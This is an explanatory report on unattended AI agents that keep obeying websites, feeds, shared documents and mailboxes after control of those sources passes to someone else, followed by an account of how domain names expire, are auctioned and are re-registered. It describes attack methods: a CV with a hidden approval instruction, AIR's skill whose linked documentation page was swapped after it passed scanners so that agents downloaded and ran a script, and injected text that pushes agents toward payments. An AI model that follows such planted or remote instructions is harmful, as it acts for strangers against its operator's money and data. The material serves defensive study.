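# Websites, feeds, documents and mailboxes that change hands while unattended AI agents still follow them

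## What an agent trusts when it trusts an address

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. Many agents work while a person watches, but an unattended agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and nobody reviews each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it up and is responsible for what it does.

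An unattended agent tends to return to the same places, such as a shop page it checks every morning or a mailbox it sorts. A monitored source is a web page, feed, shared document or mailbox that an agent reads repeatedly. The operator normally identifies it by its address, which can stay the same when control of the source changes. A domain registration can lapse and pass to a stranger, a company can sell its website, or a thief can get into an account, and the agent will still visit the same address. Whoever now controls the source can write to an agent that may hold a company's payment details.

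### Wake, fetch, read, act, sleep

A timer or an event starts the agent. The agent fetches its sources, its model reads them and decides what to do, and the agent acts on that decision and stops until the next run. Consumers can now buy this kind of agent. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that paying customers can run as often as once an hour, and others that a new Gmail message or Slack post can trigger up to 30 times an hour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers scheduled tasks that run on the company's servers while the user's laptop is closed.

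When an unattended agent starts a run in Anthropic's product, its assignment is a prompt that the user saved earlier. The agent carries out this prompt as a genuine instruction, but the prompt does not count as consent to particular actions during the run, because no user is present to consent.

Within one run the middle steps can repeat many times. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for agents that operate a browser. The agent sends the model the content of the current page together with the original task. The model returns an instruction, such as which button to click. The agent follows it and starts again with whatever page comes next. Everything on the page goes into the model, including readers' comments and advertisements.

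The agent acts under its operator's identity. A Slack message or code change from one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks appears under the user's account. A new task can read from and write to every outside service the user has connected, unless the user removes some.

An unattended agent often finishes a run without sending anyone a message. This is the normal result in OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes its "heartbeat", a turn every 30 minutes by default in which the agent read a checklist and, if nothing needed attention, returned a code that the software discarded. Agents also fetched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, through the heartbeat, according to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the replacement, an ordinary scheduled job that also runs every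 30 minutes by default, can keep notes between runs, and can also finish without a message. An operator who hears nothing for a month therefore learns very little about what the agent read. Even when Anthropic's task history lists a run as a success, that means only that the run ended without a reported failure, and the user has to open the transcript to find out what happened.

Some agents are more unattended than others. OpenAI pauses a task when an action requires the user's approval. Anthropic normally has a second model allow or block actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, but the run stops to ask a person in cases such as repeated blocks. Both checks apply to what the agent is about to do, so a person could approve a payment without learning that the page that led to it changed hands last week.

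### One stream of text

Conventional software keeps its instructions apart from the data it handles, but a language model does not. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the developer's rules, the user's request, fetched pages and the model's own earlier reasoning all reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers divide this sequence with role tags, which mark where each part came from and how much authority it carries. The developer's rules outrank the user's messages. A fetched page is tagged as "tool output", which the model should treat as information rather than as instructions.

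Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, which the model follows as if its user or operator had written it. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first academic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker does not interact with the system directly but writes something that it will later retrieve.

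David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine cannot execute the text. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, since a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack harder but still possible. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

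Ye and colleagues offer an explanation of why models don't reliably follow the labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then showed the models text that sounded like a user's request but carried the tool-output tag. In one model, the classifiers rated this text 88 percent "user" and 9 percent "tool", which suggests that its style affected the model's internal activity more than its tag did. These results don't measure behaviour, but Ye and colleagues also found that attacks on agents succeeded more often as the measured confusion between roles rose.

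Better role tags would not show an agent that a source it monitors has changed hands, because a tag identifies only the channel through which text arrived. The supplier's page is tool output when the operator sets up the agent, and it still is two years later when somebody else writes it. A model that followed every tag perfectly would still treat the old and new owners alike and accept a false price from either.

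### Name, owner, content

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's standards, explained what a web address is in an August 2004 draft of *Architecture of the World Wide Web, First Edition*. In the draft's running example, a traveller called Nadia finds the address of a weather report for Oaxaca in a magazine and types it into her browser. Then "the authority responsible for" the domain answers her browser's request.

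The line of print Nadia sees involves three separate things: a name, the party who controls it, and the content found there. The name is a string of characters that stays as the magazine printed it. W3C's *Architecture of the World Wide Web, Volume One* (2004) defines ownership of an address as a relation between the address and a "social entity", such as a person or organisation, and the owner's rights include passing the address on to another owner. The content is whatever the server returns at the time of the request, and it may be different tomorrow.

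The August draft adds that what the domain's holder sends back is, "by Internet-wide agreement, authoritative". This is awkward for agents because, when a domain passes to a new holder, the web's own rules make the new page the correct answer rather than a forgery of the old one.

Karl Dubost objected to the talk of ownership while W3C was still revising the text. In comments that Walsh (2004), one of the document's editors, took up on a public mailing list, Dubost pointed out that nobody owns a domain name for life, so no address is guaranteed to refer to the same thing indefinitely. Dubost thought "URI renting" would be more accurate (URI is the technical term for such an address). Walsh replied that who owns a domain name seemed more a legal issue than an architectural one. That may be fair for drafting purposes, but Dubost's description is more useful to an operator. Nadia needs the forecast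 only once, but an agent that checks it every four hours makes about 2,190 visits a year, and a renewal date will eventually fall between two of them.

Feeds, shared documents and mailboxes divide in the same way. A shared document has a link, a set of accounts that can edit it, and its current text. In W3C's example, Nadia's email address identifies a mailbox and refers to Nadia only indirectly. Anyone who gets into the mailbox can send mail from that address.

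Many of the checks operators use verify only the address. An allowlist, for instance, is a list of addresses that a system may contact or trust without further checks. Anthropic's scheduled tasks use one by default to limit which sites a run can reach. An allowlist can keep an agent away from unlisted sites, but it offers no protection when a listed site changes hands, because the address still matches the entry.

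### A purchasing agent

In this invented example, a small maker of garden furniture uses a purchasing agent that runs every four hours, reads four sources and buys steel tube. The agent can log in to the supplier's online shop, spend up to €5,000 per order on a company card, and send email.

| Source | Who controls it on the day of set-up | What it may make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | The supplier | Order tube when the listed price falls below a threshold |
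| News feed | A trade publisher | Bring an order forward or put it off |
| Shared instruction document | The purchasing manager and an outside consultant, who can both edit it | Change the products, the thresholds and the choice of supplier |
| Mailbox | The furniture maker, though anybody can write to it | Reply to messages, change delivery dates, pay an invoice that matches an order |

The right-hand column records what the operator intended. The feed has the mildest powers in the table, but the same model reads it in the same run as everything else, with access to the card and the mailbox. If text injected into the feed succeeds, it can use all of these powers. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. Payment is an obvious target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*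 (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites hiding text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

A hostile owner of the supplier's page might not need to inject instructions, because a false low price is enough to trigger an order, and the agent would be doing its job by placing it. The instruction document is even more exposed, since the operator has told the agent to obey it. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar choice for scheduled tasks. When an outside system starts a task and sends text with it, the text is labeled as untrusted, and Claude is told not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt permits this. An operator who permits it, or who writes "follow the shared document" into an agent's assignment, lets everyone who can edit the text instruct the agent, including people who gain access later.

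If the supplier's page has changed since the agent read it four hours ago, the supplier most likely edited it. The agent watches the page because prices change. The new price may be a mistake or a bad deal, but the operator chose this supplier and knows who to call.

The address may also have a new owner, perhaps because the supplier let its domain registration lapse and someone else took the name, or because it sold the business with the website included. The new owner has every right to publish there, so there is no break-in for the old owner to discover and report.

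An intruder with a stolen password could also be writing to the supplier's page. The supplier would still hold the domain and the public registration record would be unchanged, but the intruder would decide what the agent reads until the supplier noticed.

A change of control happens when someone new can decide a source's content, whether through a transfer of ownership or a break-in. An edit by the same owner is not a change of control, and neither is a stranger's comment in a space the owner leaves open to the public, although Shapira and colleagues showed that agents can fall for instructions planted there too.

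The text on a page is a poor guide to whether its address has changed hands. Honest suppliers often rewrite their pages, and a new owner can copy the old page exactly and wait months before changing it.

The operator of such an agent therefore needs to know how either of them could tell that a source has changed owners. The operator also needs to know what the new owner could do with the card, the shop login and the mailbox if neither noticed, and over how many runs. The purchasing agent, for example, runs about fifteen times between six o'clock on a Friday evening and eight on Monday morning.

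## Agents that fetch their instructions from a web page

The furniture maker's purchasing manager decided to let a shared document direct the agent. Operators can also grant that authority without much thought by installing a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. According to the security news site The Hacker News, the agent treats the skill's instructions roughly as it would a request from its user.

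Some skills contain only part of their instructions and direct the agent to fetch the rest from a web address and carry them out. This report calls that design fetch-and-follow. A prompt injection works only if the model mistakes outside text for an instruction, but fetch-and-follow requires no such mistake because the operator has set the agent up to obey the page. Whoever controls the page can therefore instruct the agent for as long as the skill stays installed.

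### The Moltbook heartbeat

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and most of its members ran OpenClaw. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, published two days later, the programmer Willison (2026) went through the files an agent needed to join.

A user sent the agent a link to a text file on Moltbook's site. The file contained commands for saving four files on the user's machine: the skill itself, a heartbeat file, a messaging file and a small data file. Other commands let the agent register an account, write posts and start forums. The skill also included an entry for the agent to add to its periodic task list, the local checklist behind OpenClaw's heartbeat. With this entry, the agent would fetch the heartbeat file from Moltbook's site if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, follow it, and record the time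 in its memory.

The agent already had a saved copy of the heartbeat file, but the entry pointed to the live version. An operator who had read the saved copy might not have read the instructions the agent followed on its next visit.

| Text | Location | When the agent reads it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the periodic task list | User's machine | At every wake-up | The user, and the agent itself |
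| Saved skill files | User's machine | When it uses the skill | The user, and the agent when it finds a new version on the site |
| Live heartbeat file | Moltbook's server | At the first wake-up after four hours have passed | Whoever controls the site |

The live file began with an update check, which Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues reproduce in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. The agent looked up the version number on the site and, if it differed from the saved one, downloaded the skill and heartbeat files again over the old copies. The paper describes this, slightly too broadly, as downloading the instructions again on every run. The version check hardly protects the user, because the site's owner sets the version number and the task-list entry fetches the live heartbeat file on every visit anyway.

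OpenClaw agents usually woke every half-hour, but in the spring of 2026 the default for some users of Anthropic's models was once an hour. On either schedule, an agent would visit Moltbook about five or six times a day. It woke in its main session, so the text it fetched could end up in the same conversation as its user's requests.

Instructions in the heartbeat file ran with the agent's permissions. According to Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools for software developers, a skill installed in OpenClaw inherits the ability to run commands on the machine, read and change its files, use stored passwords and keys, and send messages by email, Slack or WhatsApp. It also inherits a memory that lasts between sessions. An agent needs very little of this to post on a forum, but a new version of the heartbeat file could have used all of it.

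The model might have refused malicious instructions. Willison thought the latest models had become better at spotting and rejecting them, though still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". Willison had not dared to install OpenClaw, and so relied on reading the published files without testing what agents would do with a hostile one.

A single bad visit could also have lasting effects because, as Irregular pointed out, the agent could edit its own task list. If it copied a malicious instruction into the list, the instruction would stay there after the web page had returned to normal, and the agent would treat it as part of its local set-up. OpenClaw's tool for upgrading to scheduled jobs imports supported contents of the old list, so an entry that sends the agent to a web page may have survived the upgrade. An agent can still edit a job's notes during a run, but this does not give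 it access to other jobs.

### A leak and a sale

Willison hoped that Moltbook's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". "Rug pull" is cryptocurrency slang for a founder betraying the people who bought into a project. Here, it would mean the owner turning the heartbeat file against its users. If the site were compromised, a stranger could write the file instead.

The next day, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer about a hole in the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The database service lets customers publish such a key if they also set rules on what its holder may do, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys to users'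 OpenAI accounts.

After Moltbook's first repairs blocked access to the sensitive records, Wiz found that it could still use the key to change posts, and it edited one to prove this. Moltbook blocked write access at 00:44 UTC on 1 February and finished the repairs at 01:00, just over three hours after Wiz's first message.

Wiz changed a post in its test but did not report changing the heartbeat file, so the test does not show that an outsider could have rewritten the agents' standing instructions. But agents also read the posts, and the skill encouraged them to join in. Wiz said the vulnerability raised questions about the integrity of everything on the site while it was open.

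The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook advertised belonged to about 17,000 people, and nothing stopped one person from registering thousands of agents. Irregular had compared the site to a botnet that people join voluntarily, citing reports of millions of agents. A hostile heartbeat file would probably have reached far fewer machines than that, since many of the registered agents may never have run on a schedule.

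On 10 March, six weeks after the launch, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook and that the team would join its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta now owns the site. An agent that joined in January would have kept fetching its instructions from the same address after the sale unless its user removed the entry, and the new owner did not need the user's consent. The same would have been true for any buyer, including one that an operator would fear more than a large public company that announces its purchase.

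In May, ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, still carried a copy of the skill that pointed to the old address. The audit page, ClawHub's *Moltbook* (2026), shows a "Pass" from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, dated 12 May. But the explanation beneath the verdict classifies the skill as suspicious because of the heartbeat instruction, and cites the risk that the remote text could change or that someone could compromise the domain. The package under review contained only the main skill file, so the audit did not cover the heartbeat file that agents would follow.

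### AIR's "The Story of Skills"

Moltbook's skill openly directed agents to a page of instructions. AIR, a security start-up, tried a less obvious version on real users and described it in "The Story of Skills", a report by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo dated 22 June 2026. They say the preparation took less than an hour.

AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which instructed an agent to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no harmful text. For help installing the Stitch software, it referred the agent to a documentation page on a domain that looked like Stitch's own. AIR controlled this domain and at first pointed the link to Google's real documentation.

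AIR then tried to make the skill look trustworthy. It submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it benefited from the collection's star count. AIR also ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and through those built into skills.sh, another skill marketplace, and all of them marked it safe. An Instagram advertisement then brought it to marketers, salespeople and designers.

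Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation page with one that directed agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR used these messages to count about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and said it could have taken full control of every one.

Outsiders can confirm much of this. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the traces on GitHub and found that the skill file was still public in September and contained nothing malicious. Hoppe concluded that only the address was wrong. An honest author writing a skill for new software might well tell an agent to check the current documentation, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details.

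One of the clean verdicts is also still public. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows a "Safe" rating from 23 April, two months before AIR published its report, for a skill with that name and the same documentation address. The Hacker News attributed the failure to scanners analysing only the package they receive and not the page behind a link. This scanner did not read the page, but it detected the link, identified AIR's domain as the software vendor's and described the installation as standard procedure.

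AIR's result has some independent support. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, according to The Hacker News. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites separate research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. Even without AIR's result, these findings suggest that a clean verdict from any one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

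Only AIR received the emails it counted, and both news sites warned that nobody had confirmed the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts or the possibility of full control. The method would work the same way with far fewer agents. AIR also had a commercial reason to want a large number, because it profits if companies worry about skills like the one it wrote. Its report ended by promoting its own managed marketplace for skills. In September, Townsend (2026) reported on AIR's funding and its firewall for skills and plugins in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the product in *Partnering with Air* as vetting every add-on before an agent may use it.

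Most of these agents probably had a user present, since the skill interviews its user. That was not enough of a safeguard, because the skill had the agent handle the installation without involving the user. If an unattended agent had loaded such a skill, someone would have been even less likely to notice.

AIR controlled the domain both before and after it rewrote the page, so a check for a change of owner would have found nothing. At installation, an operator might have caught the problem by checking who owned the domain, because Google publishes the real Stitch site under one of its own addresses. After installation, only a check of the page's content could have revealed the swap.

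### Between the review and the run

Hoppe explains that the trick works because a skill is reviewed at one time and used at another. Programmers have long called this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". In a typical case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file just before the program opens it. The attacker may have only a fraction of a second to do this. With a skill that reads a remote page, the opportunity lasts as long as the skill stays installed.

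Suppose a reviewer is more careful than AIR's scanners and follows the link. On 1 March the reviewer reads both the skill and the page, finds them harmless and approves them. An agent that checks the page every four hours will read it about 186 times by the end of the month, but the reviewer can vouch only for the text that was there on 1 March.

Reviewing the skill whenever it changes would not help, because its file is still identical to the approved one. Reviewing the page weekly would be better, but the agent would still run about 42 times between reviews. To prevent the agent from following unreviewed text, either the text has to be checked on each run before the agent follows it, or the agent has to use a saved copy that matches the approved version, which is known as pinning.

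Even if the author is honest and the review was thorough, the author can later lose control of the page, for example by letting the domain lapse or giving up a GitHub username that somebody else then registers. The approved skill will keep sending agents to the same address. Its approval will still look valid because nothing in the skill records what the page contained at the time of the review.

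### How many skills do this

In early February 2026, Snyk scanned ClawHub's skills and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, reporting a total of 3,984. It used language models and fixed rules to look for several kinds of risk, two of which relate to remote pages.

| What Snyk's scanner looked for | All ClawHub skills | Top 100 on skills.sh | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or instructions that the skill loads from an outside address while running, and that can control the agent | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
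| Untrusted outside content that the skill fetches and processes, such as web pages, social media posts or responses from online services | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |

The top row is the closest available measure of fetch-and-follow, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use Moltbook's heartbeat as their example of it. If the 2.9 percent applies to all 3,984 skills, about 115 skills are in this category. But the category is broader than Moltbook's design because it also covers skills that download and run code, and it can include legitimate software. For example, skills.sh's *clawhub* (2026) shows this warning from Snyk's scanner for a skill that has to contact an outside address because it installs other skills from ClawHub.

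The 17.7 percent, or about 700 skills, depend less heavily on outside content. Such a skill may read a web page only as data, as the purchasing agent reads its news feed. A hostile owner of the page would then need prompt injection or false data to influence the agent. Snyk acknowledges that many of these skills are "benign by design", since fetching outside content is often their whole purpose. One skill can trigger both warnings, so the two percentages can't be added.

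The 21 percent is a share of only 76 skills, the ones Snyk confirmed as malicious, so it amounts to about 16 of them. Remote loading was roughly seven times as common in this group as on ClawHub overall. But if those 16 are among the 115 or so flagged skills, about 100 others used remote loading without Snyk confirming any malice. An operator who finds a remote address in a skill has good reason to look more closely, but not to assume that the author is malicious.

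The malicious sample is also biased, because Snyk's staff found the 76 skills by manually checking ones that its scanners had already flagged. This search could easily have missed a skill like AIR's, with nothing harmful in the package and a plausible link to documentation. The 21 percent may therefore understate how often attackers use remote pages, particularly attackers who hide it well.

These figures count skills. They do not measure how many agents installed them, how often those agents ran, or how many of the remote addresses have changed hands. They also describe a single moment in a market that was growing very quickly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put the number of skills on skills.sh alone at more than a million. The text of Snyk's article counts 1,467 skills with a security flaw of any kind and 76 with confirmed malicious payloads, although its headline mentions 1,467 malicious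 payloads.

### Why honest authors use the design

Authors mainly want to keep their instructions current. Moltbook was a few days old when its heartbeat file began circulating, and the file's first step was to check for a new version. Agents with an old copy might have missed new features or used commands that no longer worked. The stated reason in AIR's skill for consulting its documentation page was similar, that the software was new and still changing. An author can correct a mistake once on a remote page, and every agent will follow the correction on its next visit, without thousands of people having to reinstall anything. Whoever controls the page later can change the agents' instructions just as quickly and widely.

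Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that authors put everything a skill needs into the package and leave updates to the marketplace. The marketplace could then examine each new version before agents receive it, but its reviews would matter more, and their record so far is mixed. At the time of its survey, Snyk found that ClawHub required only a skill file and a week-old GitHub account from publishers and did no security review. By May, ClawHub showed audits, including the "Pass" for Moltbook's skill with the warning underneath. Even so, a self-contained package has the advantage that the reviewer and the agent read the same text.

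Anthropic's documentation for skills describes those that fetch from external addresses as risky because the content can change after somebody has vetted the skill, according to The Hacker News. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes another passage, which recommends using skills "only from trusted sources". That advice is sensible at installation, but it does not cover a later change of owner. A user who trusted Moltbook's founder in January could have followed it and still had an agent taking its instructions from Meta after the sale.

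## How control of a web address passes to someone else

Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, so an operator who followed the news could have known that the heartbeat file was getting a new owner. But a small steel supplier's website can change hands without any announcement. The operator's best chance of noticing may then be a period when the address returns an error or an unfamiliar page. Some changes of control involve six weeks or more of such interruption, and others involve none.

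### Expiry

A company registers a domain name for one to ten years through a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy. The registrar passes the registration to the registry, the organisation that runs all names with a particular ending. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, oversees generic endings such as .com and .org. National authorities run country endings such as .de and .uk.

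The holder of a generic domain can still recover it for a time after it expires. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues) describes the usual sequence. First, the holder can renew without penalty during an auto-renew grace period, commonly 30 to 45 days. Once the registrar deletes the registration, the holder has a 30-day redemption period to get it back, usually for an extra fee. After a further five days, called pending delete, anyone can register the name. Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle* gives the same periods for generic domains, with a grace period of 45 days.

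Suppose the purchasing agent's supplier has a .com address, the registration runs out on 1 March, and nobody renews it.

| Stage | With 30 days of grace | With 45 days of grace | What a visitor to the supplier's page sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-renew grace | 1 to 31 March | 1 March to 15 April | Possibly the usual page at first, then an error or an expiry notice for at least eight days |
| Redemption | 31 March to 30 April | 15 April to 15 May | An error, because the name no longer leads to any server |
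| Pending delete | 30 April to 5 May | 15 to 20 May | The same error |
| Open registration | From 5 May | From 20 May | An error until someone registers the name, then whatever the new holder publishes |

A stranger could therefore register the name 65 to 80 days after it expired. The supplier's page would go offline before then, mostly because of ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*. The registrar must disconnect the name from the supplier's server for at least the last eight days of the period in which the supplier can renew. If the registrar shows visitors a substitute page, that page must state clearly that the registration has expired. During redemption, the registry must stop the name from working. Including the five days of pending delete, the supplier's page would be missing for at least 43 days, or about 258 consecutive runs of the purchasing agent.

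Registrars can depart from this timetable. Under GoDaddy's *Standard domain expiration timeline*, the website and email stop working on the fifth day, which is 6 March in this example. ICANN also lets registrars delete a name at any time after it expires. This could shorten the whole process to just over five weeks, and the page would be missing throughout.

ICANN requires the registrar to warn the holder about a month before a domain expires, about a week before, and again within five days after. These warnings go to the holder, not to the people whose agents read its page. The last one may not reach even the holder if its contact address is on the expired domain, because email there may have stopped working along with the website. Even specialists can miss the warnings. Infoblox's *Drop Something?* (2026) describes how the company, which handles and monitors domain lookups for businesses,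 lost one of its own domains after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000.

A long outage can go unnoticed. Infoblox describes a domain that had delivered files for a marketing service and expired after a larger company bought the startup behind the service. Major media websites still linked to the domain. The links failed for years, apparently without anyone noticing, until a criminal group acquired the domain in February 2026 and began sending the sites' visitors to malware. The furniture maker could overlook an outage in the same way. If the supplier's page shows no price, the purchasing agent has no reason to order and may simply end its run. When prices reappear at the address in May, the agent can resume buying.

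Country domains follow their own rules. GoDaddy lists more than 50 endings that don't fit its standard timeline, mostly country endings such as .de, .fr, .nl and .uk. According to Infoblox, some country registries offer a recovery period shorter than the generic 30 days, or none. An operator in Europe whose supplier uses a country domain therefore can't count on 43 days of errors before a stranger takes over the domain.

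### Auctions before deletion

An expired name can also pass to a new owner before the registrar deletes it. Several registrars auction their customers' expired domains, and GoDaddy publishes a day-by-day timetable for its auctions. If the supplier had registered its name with GoDaddy, the auction would open on 27 March, 26 days after expiry. The supplier could renew until 30 March even if someone had bid, but from 31 March a bid would block renewal. The auctions would end on 13 April, and a winning bidder would become the registered holder, although moving the name to the winner's account can take about two more weeks. GoDaddy's *When does a domain expire* mentions a holding account for sold names, from which the old owner can't recover them.

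The auction ends 22 to 37 days before the name would have become available to everyone. Anyone can use services called WHOIS and RDAP to look up a domain's registration data, which includes its creation date, expiry date, registrar and status. A name registered again after deletion gets a new creation date, but Infoblox explains that one that changes owners before deletion typically keeps its original date. If the supplier first registered its domain in 2009, the record would still show 2009 after the auction, so the creation date alone would not reveal the new owner.

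At GoDaddy, the interruption would still last from 6 March until at least 13 April. However, ICANN requires the registry to switch a name off for 30 days only once the name is deleted. A name sold before then skips those 30 days, so a registrar that disconnects names later than GoDaddy could leave a much shorter gap.

### Counting the names that strangers take over

A domain is re-registered when a new party registers it after the earlier registration has lapsed and the registry has deleted the name. Specialist companies watch for deletions and automatically register sought-after names, sometimes less than a second after release, according to earlier research that Muzammil and colleagues cite. Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations of generic domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new generic registrations. Including the country domains it could measure,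 the total was about 65,000 a day. Infoblox identified re-registrations by their new creation dates, so these figures leave out names sold at auction before deletion.

New owners want these names for their residual trust, meaning the traffic, links, permissions and reputation that a name keeps after its owner has gone. To find out how many re-registered domains still had users, Muzammil and colleagues built a system called EchoLoc, which they presented at the MADWeb security workshop in February 2026. They ran it for 32 days in July and August 2025 on a feed of registration records and a log of domain lookups by Infoblox's business customers. EchoLoc counted a domain as re-registered if it looked newly registered but an older record showed an earlier creation date. The lookup log showed whether anyone was still trying to reach the domain.

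| What EchoLoc counted | Domains | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All re-registered domains | 1.5 million | Not assessed as a whole |
| Re-registered domains that Infoblox's customers looked up | 66,000 | 9,171 |
| Part of the 66,000 that Infoblox's threat data already covered | 43,100 | 5,330 |
| Part of the 66,000 that was new to Infoblox | 22,900 | 3,841 |

The "over 9,000" malicious domains are thus about 14 percent of the 66,000 that customers looked up, not of the 1.5 million. More than half of the 9,171 came from threat data that Infoblox already had. EchoLoc's classifier found the other 3,841.

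To judge an unfamiliar domain, EchoLoc saved the page's code and a screenshot. It grouped pages that looked alike, examined one from each group, and gave the rest the same verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how threatening the examined page seemed and gave a confidence level for that rating. A second, simpler classifier combined these ratings with features of the code and screenshot to reach a verdict. The researchers had trained this classifier on 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had sorted by hand.

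In testing, the classifier was right 98.1 percent of the time. It caught 95 percent of the malicious sites, and 95 percent of the sites it flagged as malicious were. If that second rate also holds for the 3,841 domains flagged as malicious, about 190 of them are false alarms. The count of harmless domains is less certain. EchoLoc collected pages from only 88 percent of the unfamiliar domains, but the published totals divide all of them into malicious and benign, so some of the "benign" domains may have had no website yet.

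Muzammil and colleagues also report that EchoLoc analysed 144.6 million "new domain registrations" in 32 days. This figure probably refers to records that arrived in the feed, about 4.5 million a day, many of them for domains that already existed. It is too high to be a count of newly created domains. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) puts the number of generic domains created in all of 2025 at nearly 85 million. Country domains, which Interisle's figure leaves out, can't explain the difference. DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Q3 2025* counts 378.5 million registered domains of every kind at the end of September 2025, so more than a third of them would have had to be created during EchoLoc's 32 days.

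How common re-registration appears depends on the total it is measured against. Muzammil and colleagues calculate that re-registrations made up 1.04 percent of their total. Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026) gives a more suitable total of eight to ten million new domains a month. EchoLoc's 1.5 million would be about 14 to 18 percent of that, close to the share Infoblox found a year later.

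The study has other limits. Registration records usually hide the holder's name, so the researchers assumed that every re-registration meant a new owner. This is reasonable because the old owner has many chances to renew, but it will sometimes be wrong. They could see lookups only from Infoblox's business customers. EchoLoc relies on a new creation date, so it would miss names auctioned before deletion and domains in countries whose registries don't publish the date. Two of the four authors work for Infoblox, which sells protection against such domains.

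For the operator of an agent, the 66,000 names that business computers looked up after they changed hands may matter more than the 9,171. EchoLoc looked for websites that are dangerous to people, and 3,039 of the 3,841 it found were gambling sites. A purchasing agent checking steel prices is unlikely to order from a gambling site. If a new owner copied a steel supplier's old page and lowered one price, EchoLoc would probably class the page as benign. Some of the lookups of the 66,000 names, however, may have come from people who wanted the new site.

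At least some of this traffic came from software. The most heavily used of the newly found malicious domains had once delivered stylesheets and scripts to other websites, many of which had probably never removed the old address from their code. Computers at 1,121 businesses looked it up about 2.25 million times, counting lookups before and after it changed hands. That volume was exceptional, since about 80 percent of the newly found malicious domains received roughly a hundred lookups or fewer.

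### What buyers spend and do

Many buyers of expired domains are investors who hope to resell them, and security companies buy some to keep them away from criminals. An investor may leave a domain "parked", with a placeholder page instead of a real site. In December 2025, Krebs on Security reported on a study that found most parked domains now direct visitors to scams or malware.

The largest criminal buyer that Infoblox has identified is a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire*, from August 2026, describes how the group uses pirated football broadcasts to attract customers for online betting. Some of its domains are cheap new names that resemble its own brands. Others, which it bought at auction, mostly through GoDaddy, had belonged to organisations such as a French football club, a Brazilian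 community bank and a General Electric health campaign. One came from a British advertising company that collapsed in 2017, and thousands of other websites still contact that domain every day.

Infoblox confirmed that Sable Squirrel had paid more than $430,000 for about 160 expired domains, an average of roughly $2,700 each. From this, it estimated that the group had spent over $7 million in total, which would buy about 2,600 domains at the same average price. Infoblox could price only the 160 individually, so its estimate is too high if they were more expensive than the rest. Even the confirmed amount shows that an expired domain can be worth far more to a criminal than a new one.

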